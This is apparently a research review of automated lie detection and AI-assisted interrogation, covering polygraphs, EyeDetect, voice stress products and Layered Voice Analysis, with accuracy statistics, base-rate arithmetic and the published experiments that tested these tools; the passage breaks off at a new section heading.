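# Automated Deception Detection and AI-Assisted Interrogation: What the Evidence Shows

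## What the tools claim to do and how their accuracy is measured

Automated deception detection uses instruments and software to judge whether a person is telling the truth. AI-assisted interrogation uses artificial intelligence to plan, conduct or support the questioning of witnesses and suspects. Police forces, border agencies and security services have bought or tested lie-detecting machines for decades, and some are now considering AI for questioning as well. Attempts to detect lies are much older. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* (Vicianova, 2015) describes a Chinese procedure from about 1000 BC in which a suspect held dry rice in the mouth and then spat it out. If the rice was still dry, the suspect was judged guilty, because fear reduces saliva. Modern tools use sensors, but they too infer deception, which cannot be observed directly, from things that can be measured.

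In this report, credibility assessment means any procedure, human or mechanical, for judging whether someone is telling the truth, including machines that score truthfulness. The US Defense Department uses the term more narrowly. *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007), a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, reports a directive that limits it to physiological and behavioural measures of "the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". An honest witness with a wrong memory should pass such a test, because it is meant to detect lying, not error.

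Machines can also help with questioning. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can converse, summarise and classify, might suggest follow-up questions to an officer or conduct the interview itself. Scoring and questioning are hard to separate in practice. A polygraph examiner already does both, reading the charts and pressing the examinee about them, and an interviewer can confront a suspect with any score a machine produces.

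The scoring tools differ mainly in what they measure. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and sweating during questioning. Polygraph Next, a planned American programme, would take bodily readings from a distance and score them with machine learning. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets US government staff, wants $30.3 million over five years for the programme. Congress had not approved the money when Stanciuc (2026) described the request in September in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*. EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus, uses infrared cameras to track pupil dilation and eye movement while a person answers questions on a screen, and its software turns the measurements into a "credibility score", according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*.

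Face-reading tools look for small movements, including micro-expressions, which last a fraction of a second and supposedly betray a hidden emotion. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl tried such software for border checks. Voice stress analysis is claimed to detect stress or deception from the sound of a voice, and American police have used one such product, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer. Other methods use only the words. In Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN), a trained person applies a set of criteria to a statement. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, list the FBI and US Army intelligence among the agencies with training in SCAN. Software can also do the coding. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, describe the usual method, which is to collect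 statements labelled true or false, convert the text into numbers, train a classifier on them, and apply it to new statements.

Agencies sometimes pursue more than one channel. Declassified slides showed that the Pentagon was preparing tools for text, voices and faces as of July 2026. Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the Pentagon's vetting agency has since said the polygraph modernisation involves no LLMs, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis. The statement did not address other models in the slides that search speech and writing for deceptive patterns.

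### Two styles of questioning

Accusatorial interrogation presumes guilt and aims at a confession. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, named after John E. Reid, a mid-twentieth-century American polygraph examiner. The investigator begins with a calmer interview and judges from the suspect's answers and demeanour whether they are lying. If the investigator decides that they are, the interrogation begins. The investigator asserts that the suspect did it, cuts off denials, suggests reasons that make the act seem more excusable, and then offers a choice between two accounts of the crime, both of which are admissions. Some interrogators also use a false-evidence ploy, in which they claim to have incriminating evidence that does not exist or show the suspect fabricated evidence. An innocent person whom the investigator misreads as a liar therefore enters a stage meant to wear down denials.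 A machine's score could easily replace the investigator's hunch in deciding who is interrogated.

Investigative interviewing aims at a full and accurate account, whichever side it helps. British police adopted the PEACE model (planning and preparation; engage and explain; account; closure; evaluation) in the early 1990s, after a series of wrongful convictions based on confessions. The interviewer asks open questions and lets the person talk, and only then probes gaps and raises evidence that conflicts with the account. When lies come to light, it is because they conflict with other evidence, so interviewers have much less need to judge demeanour. International guidance has moved in the same direction. The *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, published by the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) in May 2021, seek to replace coercive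 interrogation with interviews that build rapport. They are known as the Méndez Principles, after the former UN torture rapporteur Juan Méndez. Blue Line's *The implications of Méndez Principles for Canada* reports that Méndez wanted police to abandon manipulation as well as outright coercion. The United Nations police (UNPOL) has built the principles into its own interviewing manual.

### What counts as a correct result

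Every accuracy figure depends on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was true or false. This knowledge is often less reliable than readers might assume from the figure. Loconte and colleagues graded the quality of ground truth in 289 reports on software that analyses statements. Only 36 reports, about 12%, used tasks in which researchers could check what each person said, such as describing an object or committing a mock crime. In another 110, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply, although people mix true memories into their lies and sometimes false details into honest accounts. A further 75 inferred the truth from a proxy such as a court's decision or a rater's impression. When the proxy is a rater's impression, the accuracy figure partly measures how often the software agrees with human guesses.

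Even when the facts are known, whether a test result counts as correct can depend on what the test was meant to detect. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, gives an example from polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy. Among the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 showed a "significant response", admitted to minor security lapses such as "pillow talk", and kept their clearance. If the programme was looking for spies, these were 85 false alarms. Some of its representatives counted them as successes and concluded that the test was highly accurate. But the committee was also told many times that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some minor lapse. If the test was meant to detect such lapses, it missed them in many of the employees who passed.

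Two numbers describe how a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of lies that the test flags as lies, and specificity is the share of truthful statements that it passes as truthful. Most tests produce a graded score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as deceptive. Lowering the threshold catches more liars but accuses more truthful people, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The National Research Council calls a low threshold "suspicious" and a high one "friendly", and stresses that the choice is one of policy. Examiners differ in how readily they judge people deceptive, even from identical charts. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters rated the polygraph charts of 30 people on an eight-point scale. With the same cutoff on that scale, the share of innocent people wrongly classed as guilty ran from 27% for the most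 cautious interpreter to 76% for the least.

The National Research Council compared tests using an accuracy index that does not depend on choosing a threshold. The index is the area under a curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people accused at every possible threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect test, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truthful person. A test with an index of 0.90 classifies about 82% of people correctly, not 90%, at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally likely.

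"Percent correct" is a more common measure and easier to understand, but it is also easier to inflate. An examiner can raise it by calling difficult charts inconclusive and leaving them out. In nine US Defense Department datasets, the share of charts without an opinion ranged from 0 to 50%. Researchers can also inflate it by testing a tool on the same data they used to build it. Kleinberg and colleagues found this in 81% of the studies from 2010 to 2017 that reported accuracy. In their simulation, a tool with 19 indicators unrelated to lying could appear up to 84% accurate with 40 participants. Testing the tool on statements that weren't used to build it avoids this problem. When Kleinberg and colleagues did so with real SCAN data, accuracy dropped from 62% to 51%, no better than chance.

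### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Sensitivity and specificity start from the truth and ask what the test will do. An official with a failed test on the desk has the opposite problem: how likely is it that this person lied? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are in fact lying. It depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are in fact lying:

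PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the proportion of all people tested who lie and fail the test. The denominator is that proportion plus the proportion who tell the truth and fail.

The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This assumption favors the polygraph, because the median index in the laboratory datasets the council reviewed was 0.86, and it expected lower accuracy in the field.

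Suppose first that the agency sets the threshold to flag 80% of the spies. Eight spies fail the test and two pass. The test also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, so its specificity is 84%. The base rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001, so the numerator of the formula is 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0008. The denominator adds the false alarms to that figure, and they come to 0.16 × 0.999, or about 0.16. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives a PPV of about 0.005, which means that about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy.

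The agency might instead set the threshold to spare the innocent. Now only 39 loyal employees fail, a specificity of 99.6%, but just two of the ten spies fail with them. The PPV rises to 2 in 41, or about 5%. Most of the flagged people are still innocent, and eight spies have a pass to show for it. The committee ran the same test on 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half were guilty, and the results look like those of a different instrument:

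| People tested | Threshold | Liars flagged | Liars passed | Truthful people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Friendly | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 guilty | Suspicious | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 83% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 guilty | Friendly | 1,000 | 4,000 | 19 | 98% |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both halves of the table, but the proportion of liars differs. Wrongly flagging 16% of truthful people is tolerable among the suspects, where there is one truthful person for every liar. Among the employees there are 999 for every liar, so the false alarms far outnumber the spies caught. For half of the flagged employees to be spies, with sensitivity still at 80%, the test could wrongly flag only 8 of the 9,990 loyal ones, which would require a specificity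 of 99.92%.

Percent correct does not show any of this. The friendly setting classifies 99.5% of the employees correctly, while passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

A flag can help narrow an investigation even though it doesn't prove guilt. The suspicious threshold shrinks the pool from 10,000 people to 1,606 and keeps eight of the ten spies in it, so a flagged employee is about five times as likely to be a spy as an employee picked at random. Medicine uses imperfect tests in this way, but usually where the condition is less rare or a more accurate test can follow. The National Research Council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph, which leaves investigators to examine 1,606 people by ordinary means. The Council advised agencies that screen to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

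The base rate in the example is an assumption, since nobody knows how many spies an agency employs. The rate also depends on the type of lie. Far more employees have presumably let slip a classified detail than have spied, so a flag for that lesser offence would more likely be correct. The same calculation applies to any technique of similar accuracy, whether it measures sweat, pupil size or language.

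### What each kind of evidence can show

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers know who took the money because they told those people to take it, but neither the liars nor the truthful participants fear the consequences. The National Research Council judged that experiments overstate the polygraph's accuracy, partly because people and procedures vary less in a laboratory than in the field. Polygraph practitioners argue that experiments understate it because real stakes make lies easier to detect, but the Council found neither a convincing theory nor good data to support that claim. Real stakes also frighten innocent people, and a truthful person who knows that the examiner suspects them may react much as a liar would.

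In field tests, the fear of being caught is real, but researchers seldom know for certain who lied. They often rely on confessions to decide, and the test itself influences who confesses because examiners press the people who fail. A guilty person who fails and then confesses is counted as a success for the machine, while one who passes goes home without further questioning, and the mistake may never be discovered. Worse, an innocent person who fails and falsely confesses is also counted as a success. A high number of admissions does not prove that a device works either, because people answer more truthfully when they believe a machine can detect their lies. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect and have produced it with inert equipment.

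Case records, such as court files and the histories of people who confessed to crimes they had not committed, document actual harm. Sometimes a recording shows step by step how an interrogator used a test result to obtain the confession. But these records cannot show how often such harm occurs, because they do not reveal how many innocent people were treated the same way and did not confess, or how many confessed and never cleared their names.

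## Whether lying leaves a measurable trace

A lie-detecting tool can work only if lying produces some inner state, such as fear or mental effort, that changes the speaker's body, voice or wording in a way the tool can detect. The change also has to be rare in people who are telling the truth, and most of the theories have difficulty with this last condition.

### Fear and arousal

The oldest theory is that liars fear exposure, and that fear quickens the pulse, raises blood pressure and makes people sweat. Vicianova traces it from Erasistratus, a Greek physician of the third century BC who tried to detect deception from the pulse, to the polygraph of 1921. Fear does have these effects, but so do anger and embarrassment, and a practised liar may feel little fear. Vicianova notes that none of the responses a polygraph records is specific to lying or always present when someone lies. The psychologist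 Paul Ekman used the term "Othello error" for mistaking a truthful person's fear for a liar's, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his innocent wife's distress as proof of guilt.

Polygraph examiners try to get round this by comparing each person's reactions to different questions. In the control question test, the examiner asks about the crime and also asks vaguer questions about misdeeds, such as whether the person has ever taken something that belonged to someone else. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to the vaguer ones. The comparison corrects for some people sweating more than others, but it can't remove the fear of a false accusation, because an innocent person can also see which questions matter.

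### Emotion in the face

Another theory is that people cannot fully control their faces, so a hidden emotion shows. In 1862 the French neurologist Duchenne observed that a happy smile involves the muscle around the eye as well as the one that lifts the corners of the mouth. The eye muscle is hard to move at will. Ekman later built a system for coding every visible facial movement and studied who could spot lies from them. In a 1991 study, US Secret Service agents did best among several professions. But the lies were told by videotaped nurses concealing their emotions, and Vicianova points out that the results may not apply to other kinds of lies.

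Emotion is difficult to read from a face even when no one is lying. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but that expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. The same movement can also accompany different emotions or none. Someone who scowls may only be concentrating, for example, so software could detect every scowl and still be wrong about who is angry. A lie detector would also have to infer deceit from anger or fear, and an innocent person under questioning has reason to feel both.

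Micro-expressions are supposed to reveal an emotion before the person suppresses it. Porter and ten Brinke (2008), in *Reading Between the Lies*, showed people emotional pictures, asked them to show, hide or fake a reaction, and examined the video frame by frame. Faked emotions produced more inconsistent expressions than real ones, so faking did leave some trace. But micro-expressions made up only 2% of all expressions, about a fifth of the participants produced any, and none involved the whole face. A border guard or camera looking for micro-expressions would usually find none, whether or not the traveller was lying.

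### A tremor in the voice

Sellers of voice stress analysis start from a real finding. The British physiologist Olof Lippold studied a tiny tremor of 8 to 12 cycles per second (Hz) in voluntary muscles. The sellers say that the muscles of the larynx have this tremor too, that the stress of lying changes it, and that software can detect the change in a recording.

Eriksson and Lacerda (2007), in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, examined the papers by Lippold's group. The papers were about muscles that move the body, mainly those of the arms, legs and fingers, and contained nothing about lie detection. One company credited Lippold with finding the tremor in the human voice, but the paper it credited was entirely about the middle finger of the left hand. Proponents also disagree about what stress does to the tremor. One seller wrote that lying raises its frequency, while according to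 an article defending the technology, the tremor tends to disappear.

Eriksson and Lacerda found only one experiment that looked for the tremor in the larynx muscles, where the theory requires it to occur. In 1981 Shipp and Izdebski placed electrodes in these muscles in a young man while he held a vowel, and found no regular rhythm between 1 and 20 Hz. The same equipment showed a clear peak at 9 Hz in his biceps. One subject is weak evidence, and the larynx may tremble at some other frequency, as the eye does at around 84 Hz. But a device tuned to 8 to 12 Hz would not detect a tremor outside that range.

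One cycle of a 10 Hz tremor lasts a tenth of a second, which is longer than most speech sounds, so the larynx often readjusts several times within a cycle. A short "no" therefore contains very little tremor to measure. Even a perfect measure of stress would not distinguish the stress of lying from any other kind.

At least one product, the Diogenes Lantern, did not measure the tremor. In tests for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reported by Eriksson and Lacerda, engineers fed it artificial tones with tremors of 1 to 25 Hz, and its stress reading hardly changed. It responded instead to changes in sound energy between 20 and 40 Hz. In most accuracy trials, voice stress products have performed near chance.

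### What Layered Voice Analysis computes

The Israeli company Nemesysco advertised that its Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) could find "brain activity traces" in speech. Because the method is patented, outsiders can check what it does.

Liberman, in *Apparatus and methods for detecting emotions*, the American patent, describes the steps. A digital recording is a long row of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The program takes a short segment, for example half a second, and looks for two shapes. A "thorn" is three numbers in a row of which the middle one is higher than both its neighbours, or lower than both, by however little. A "plateau" is a run of about 3 to 20 numbers that barely change from one to the next. From these shapes the program computes four quantities, to which the product gives psychological names:

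| Code | What the program computes | What the user is told it shows |
|---|---|---|
| SPT | Average number of thorns | Emotional stress |
| SPJ | Average number of plateaus | Cognitive stress |
| JQ | Standard error of plateau length | Global stress |
| AVJ | Average plateau length | Level of thinking |

The operator first records a few segments while the person is supposedly calm and truthful. The program measures how far later segments depart from this baseline, combines the differences into scores, and compares the scores with fixed cutoffs. In one example from the patent, a lie score between 50 and 60 indicates sarcasm or humour, 60 to 130 truthfulness, 130 to 170 inaccuracy or exaggeration, and above 170 untruthfulness.

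Eriksson and Lacerda's main objection is that thorns and plateaus depend on how the equipment digitises the sound. At 8,000 samples a second, a common rate for telephones, a plateau of 3 to 20 samples lasts roughly 0.4 to 2.5 milliseconds. At a music CD's 44,100 samples a second, even the longest plateau lasts less than half a millisecond, so the same rule picks out different features of the same voice. The program would also score a barking dog or an idling engine. The patent gives no reason why thorns should indicate emotional stress rather than, say, thinking. When the two phoneticians rebuilt the program and ran an interview with a Swedish politician through it, the output was "untruthfulness" and "low stress". After they swapped the labels, the output was "truthfulness" and "high stress", which sounded just as plausible.

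Eriksson and Lacerda call the computations "basically no more than statistics based on digitization artefacts", which is a slight overstatement. A sound with more high-frequency energy has more turning points, so a count of thorns gives crude information about the sound, and Eriksson and Lacerda acknowledge an indirect relationship. But no evidence connects the count to an emotion, let alone to a lie.

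The product may have changed since. *Is organizational intervention using Layered Voice Analysis effective* (Tani, Takao and colleagues, 2024), a trial on the mental health of call-centre staff, describes the formulas as a trade secret but cites the same patent. Two of its authors were from an LVA supplier. Emotion Logic's current documentation, *About Layered Voice Analysis (LVA™)*, refers to 151 "bio-markers" and says the product still estimates mental effort from AVJ, the patent's code for average plateau length. It also warns that one of the product's nine "deception patterns" may indicate background noise. Sellers were still promoting LVA for hiring and fraud detection in June 2026 (ITWeb, *Turning talk into actionable data*, 2026).

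Nemesysco responded to Eriksson and Lacerda's article with a legal threat. In a December 2008 notice, now shown above the article's abstract, the journal's publisher reported that the company and its founder, Amir Liberman, considered the article highly defamatory and inaccurate. The publisher removed the full text from its website and agreed to print a letter of reply. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Company threatens litigation* (2009), the company also threatened to sue the two researchers if they wrote on the subject again. The publisher was British, and English libel law at the time put the burden of proof on the defendant. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009) argues that the publisher could probably have proved the claims, but only at great cost.

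Some of the complaint was fair. The journal admitted that it should have invited the company to comment. The article included a passage about Liberman's lack of a degree, and Lacerda told The Local (2009) that the article was "rather provocatively written". But none of this affects the analysis of the algorithm, and the journal did not retract it.

### Mental effort and invented detail

Many researchers now prefer theories that do not depend on emotion. A liar has to invent an account, keep it consistent, hold back the truth and watch whether the listener believes it, which should take effort. *Lying takes time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies in which people answered on a computer, lying or telling the truth as the task required. Lies took about one standard deviation longer, which is a large effect. In ordinary conversation the delay mostly disappears,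 perhaps because liars can prepare. Effort, like fear, is also not specific to lying. An honest witness trying to recall an ordinary day three years ago may work harder than a suspect with a rehearsed alibi.

A related theory is that accounts of real events should contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones, because the person perceived what they describe. Much of the software that analyses statements relies on this idea, and liars do give fewer details on average. But a liar can describe a real evening and change the date, and an honest person may have forgotten the details.

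### 158 cues and 54% accuracy

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) tested all these theories against 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truthful people. The cues ranged from gaze and fidgeting to pitch and the amount of detail, and most showed no clear link to lying. Eye contact, which many people watch for, was practically the same in both groups. Liars did tend to sound tenser, speak at a higher pitch and tell less detailed and less plausible stories.

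The differences that remained were small, as measured by *d*, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. For pitch, *d* was about 0.2. If pitch follows a bell curve in both groups, the best possible cutoff would classify about 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The amount of detail, with a *d* of about 0.3, would give 56%. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, consider such cues almost useless for judging an individual because they vary so much between people, and even within one person telling the truth.

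People with no special training or equipment tell lies from truth about as accurately as the pitch cutoff does. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 such judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truthful statements but only 47% of the lies, because people lean towards believing what they hear.

People are poor at detecting lies mainly because the behavioural signs of lying are faint. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the cues that sway people's judgments with the cues that accompany actual lies, and found that the two sets overlapped heavily. Whatever people say they look for, they mostly respond to the right behaviour. This leaves a machine less room to do better than if people were watching for the wrong signs.

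Defenders of behavioural lie detection object that most of this research had students tell trivial lies with an experimenter's permission. DePaulo and colleagues did find stronger cues when people were motivated to succeed and when they lied about wrongdoing. Permission seems to matter less. Wright and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which smiling was the only cue that changed when liars had no permission to lie. But stronger cues in liars would help only if truthful people under the same strain did not start to show them too.

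### Combining many weak cues

The best argument for automated detection is that cues can be useful in combination even though each one is weak, just as several vague symptoms together may point to one disease. A machine can also track hundreds of signals at once and find patterns that no person would notice. The 158-cue analysis cannot rule out such patterns, since it covers only behaviour that researchers had thought to measure.

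The arithmetic supports the argument up to a point. Suppose a tool combines *n* cues, each with the same small *d*, and every pair of cues has a correlation of *r* among liars and among truthful people. With bell curves, the best combination has

combined *d* = *d* × √( *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) )

If each cue has a *d* of 0.2 and the cues are uncorrelated, combining 25 of them gives a *d* of 1.0 and 69% accuracy, and combining 100 gives 84% accuracy. If the correlation between cues is just 0.2, 25 cues give 58% accuracy, and adding more never raises accuracy above 59%. Cues are likely to be correlated when they share a cause. Pulse, sweat and vocal pitch all rise with arousal, so measuring all three partly measures the same thing three times. This is a reason to combine different kinds of evidence, such as arousal and the content of a statement, rather than add more sensors of one kind.

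Real cues also differ in strength, and a machine has to learn from examples how much weight to give each. The more patterns it searches, the more it will find by chance, as happened in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation with meaningless indicators. To work on people outside those examples, the learned pattern has to hold across ages, languages and temperaments, and for lies with real consequences. The examples also have to be reliably known to be true or false, and such examples are scarce outside the laboratory.

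### Liars who know the method

People would still try to beat a tool that passed all these tests. Their tricks, called countermeasures, can work even if the liar isn't calm. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) explained the control question test to guilty participants in a mock crime and trained them for up to half an hour. The participants bit their tongues, pressed their toes to the floor or counted backwards by sevens during the vaguer comparison questions. This strengthened their reactions to those questions, so their reactions to questions about the crime no longer stood out. About half of them beat the test, and the tricks were hard to detect.

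Countermeasures can also defeat newer tests. Wright and colleagues warn that they may make lie detection by brain scan useless in practice. They cite an experiment by Ganis and colleagues (2011), in which brain scans identified every liar, but accuracy fell to 33% once participants learned to make tiny finger and toe movements at chosen moments. Suchotzki and colleagues found that people can defeat tests based on reaction time.

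All these tests compare a person's responses with that same person's responses to something else, and the person can manipulate either set. LVA's calibration could in principle be manipulated in the same way, though this matters little if the score does not track lying. A robust tool would need a signal that liars cannot suppress during the relevant questions or imitate during the others. Keeping the method secret helps only until someone obtains a copy, and it prevents independent testing in the meantime. A fair trial would include liars who know how the tool works and have practised on it, because a foreign intelligence service or a smuggling ring could train its people in the same way.

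## Laboratory tests of machines that read the body, eyes, face and voice

In a laboratory, researchers know who is lying and can hide this from the machine's operator. This blinding matters because an operator who watches the suspect or knows the case might guess correctly without the machine. In a double-blind test, nobody involved in scoring a statement knows whether it is true. Some of the strictest double-blind tests have been of voice products.

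### Lies under threat of electric shock

*Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) at the University of Florida. The Counterintelligence Field Activity, then a Pentagon agency, funded the work. The researchers recruited people with strong views on subjects such as religion or gun control and had them read out statements that sharply contradicted those views, believing that friends or peers would see them do it. In the harshest condition, the speakers also faced electric shocks at the highest level they could tolerate. The same people read true statements, both calmly and under threat of shock, and lied calmly about neutral matters such as their address.

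Of 78 volunteers, the researchers kept 48 whose pulse, sweating and answers to two questionnaires confirmed that they were stressed. Stress rose by an average of 141% on a combined measure.

The CVSA turns a short sound into a chart. Its operator looks for "blocking", a squarish outline that supposedly appears when stress suppresses the tremor in the voice. To stop operators from judging by content, the researchers put a neutral sentence in each passage and cut single syllables from it, choosing moments when pulse and sweating peaked. Three groups then judged 300 of these samples blind: two Florida researchers certified by the manufacturer, three experienced operators sent by the manufacturer, and five phoneticians who had received only brief instructions.

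Lies told under high stress and truths told calmly should have been the easiest to tell apart. The manufacturer's operators flagged 65% of these lies but also 70% of the truths. The Florida researchers flagged 64% of the lies and 62% of the truths, and the phoneticians did about as well as the experts. The charts did not reveal stress either. When everyone was telling the truth, the manufacturer's operators saw stress in 61% of the stressed samples and 70% of the calm ones.

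The team also tested recordings from a survival course in which American military trainees lied to interrogators and faced punishment if caught. The trainees' hearts typically beat 140 to 170 times a minute while they lied, compared with about 50 at rest. The manufacturer's operators flagged 19% of the lies and 45% of the truthful answers. The set had only 56 one-word answers, and some of the truthful ones came from laboratory staff.

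The manufacturer has argued that mock crimes involve too little jeopardy for a fair test, but CVSA specialists approved the mock theft that Janniro and Cestaro (1996) used in a Pentagon study. Hollien and colleagues also point out that if their speakers had felt too little stress, the operators should have flagged almost nobody, but they flagged most of the calm, truthful samples. A fairer complaint is that Hollien's experiment tested the charts without testing the examiner's skill. The speakers read from prepared text and the operators saw isolated syllables, while a police examiner compares a suspect's answers to a series of questions. The Florida team suggests that this skill, or the device's value as a prop, may explain the successes that police report.

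### The manufacturer's 98%

The manufacturer cites much higher figures from criminal cases. NITV Federal Services' *Newest Study Finds the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer® to Be 98% Accurate* (2024) describes interviews with people suspected of child sexual abuse, in which every examination that indicated stress led to a verifiable disclosure. That figure covers only people whose examinations indicated stress, so it does not show the test's specificity, or how often it correctly clears truthful people. The test results could also have influenced the interviews that produced the disclosures.

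An older study, which the company has cited for an accuracy of about 96%, has the same problem. *NITV Falsely Claims Peer-Reviewed Study Shows CVSA Is Highly Accurate* (2020), published by AntiPolygraph.org, a site that campaigns against lie detectors, reports that the study's lead author had used a different, older device and sat on the board of the CVSA analysts' association. According to a critique reproduced on the same page by Jim Wygant, an examiner for the rival polygraph, 303 of the 329 examinations indicated stress and 292 ended in a confession. The 96% is 292 divided by 303. But 89% of all examinations ended in a confession, so a device that flagged people at random would also have scored about 89% if its results had no influence on who confessed.

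According to the same site, the company has admitted in court that "the CVSA is not capable of lie detection". Industry Insider's *CDCR to Ban Voice-Stress Lie Detector Likened to ‘Ouija Board’* reports that California's prison system proposed banning the device in August 2024, citing the scientific consensus, after using it for at least two decades.

### The same recordings, scored by Layered Voice Analysis

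Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009), in *Stress and Deception in Speech*, ran the Florida recordings through Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), again with Pentagon funding. This software needs whole sentences rather than single syllables. Two certified Florida researchers accepted the program's final report without applying their own judgment. Two experienced instructors, chosen by the manufacturer, analyzed the recordings by their own methods and agreed on each verdict.

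The table gives the results for both products on the easiest comparison, stressful lies against calm truths. The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates:

d′ = *z*(share of lies flagged) − *z*(share of truths flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, the same scale as *d* for single cues such as pitch. Zero means the test separates lies from truths no better than chance, and the Florida team took 1 as the minimum for a useful device.

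| Product and operators | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, Florida researchers | 64% | 62% | 0.05 |
| CVSA, manufacturer's operators | 65% | 70% | −0.14 |
| LVA, Florida researchers | 50% | 60% | −0.25 |
| LVA, manufacturer's instructors | 52% | 40% | 0.30 |

The last row, which looks slightly better than guessing, is the best of the 14 comparisons that the two LVA teams made. In 12 of the 14, the teams flagged samples without the lie or stress in question more often than samples with it. LVA's own stress measure, called JQ, was no better. The manufacturer counts a speaker as stressed when JQ averages 35 or more, but it averaged 36 for the calm recordings and 34 for the stressed ones.

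Nemesysco's public reply to its critics addressed Eriksson and Lacerda's article, not this experiment. A press release quoted in AntiPolygraph.org's *Nemesysco Controversy Roundup* called the article "so-called 'scientific research'" and wrongly said that it had been withdrawn. Later evidence has not supported the product. Horvath, Mccloughan and colleagues (2013) tested it on police questioning in *Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments*, and Discover reported the results as more bad news for voice lie detection. Both products also did poorly in a jail.

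### How EyeDetect turns reading into a score

EyeDetect has much better results, but most of them come from its developers. In *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test*, Kircher and Raskin (2016) review the evidence and disclose financial interests in Converus, which sells EyeDetect.

In a typical experiment, the researchers tell some participants to take $20 from a secretary's purse and lie about it. They tell everyone that other participants are stealing an exam, although in the simpler version nobody does. Participants earn a bonus if they appear innocent. They then read 48 statements on a screen and answer true or false as quickly and accurately as possible. Sixteen statements are about the cash, 16 are about the exam and 16 are about neutral matters. Each participant sees the set five times, for a total of 240 answers.

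Meanwhile, a camera tracks the eyes. For each statement, the software measures how much the pupil widens, how often the gaze stops on the text, how long the person takes to read it and how quickly they answer. It then subtracts the average reaction to the exam statements from the average reaction to the cash statements. The thief, unlike an innocent person, should react differently to the two topics. The differences are tiny. In one experiment, the average change in pupil width was less than a tenth of a millimetre.

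A formula called logistic regression combines the most useful differences into one number:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is one of the differences, such as the difference in pupil size, and each *b* is a weight that the developers calculated from earlier participants they knew to be guilty or innocent. In the experiments, a probability above 0.5 counts as deceptive. The commercial product reports credibility on a scale from 1 to 99.

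Liars read incriminating statements faster and with fewer stops, although the developers had expected them to take longer. Kircher and Raskin now think that liars work hard to answer quickly and that their speed gives them away. The effect is probably real, since it has recurred in several experiments, but the explanation deserves less confidence because they proposed it after seeing the data.

A test that compares reactions to two topics can also miss someone who lies about both, because they may react to both almost equally and the test treats similar reactions as a sign of honesty. An innocent person may appear deceptive because one of the accusations upsets them more.

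Across seven experiments with 638 people, the formulas correctly classified about 86% of the participants whose data were used to build them and about 83% of other participants (82% of the guilty and 84% of the innocent). This is far more accurate than the voice products were. The experiments included students in Mexico and the Middle East. Accuracy was slightly lower in the Middle East, where the researchers had to change how they used the pupil data. In unpublished pilot work, the test was ineffective for poor readers. Nobody had studied countermeasures by 2016, though Kircher and Raskin expected that the pressure to answer quickly would make cheating difficult.

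### Drug users and supposed non-spies

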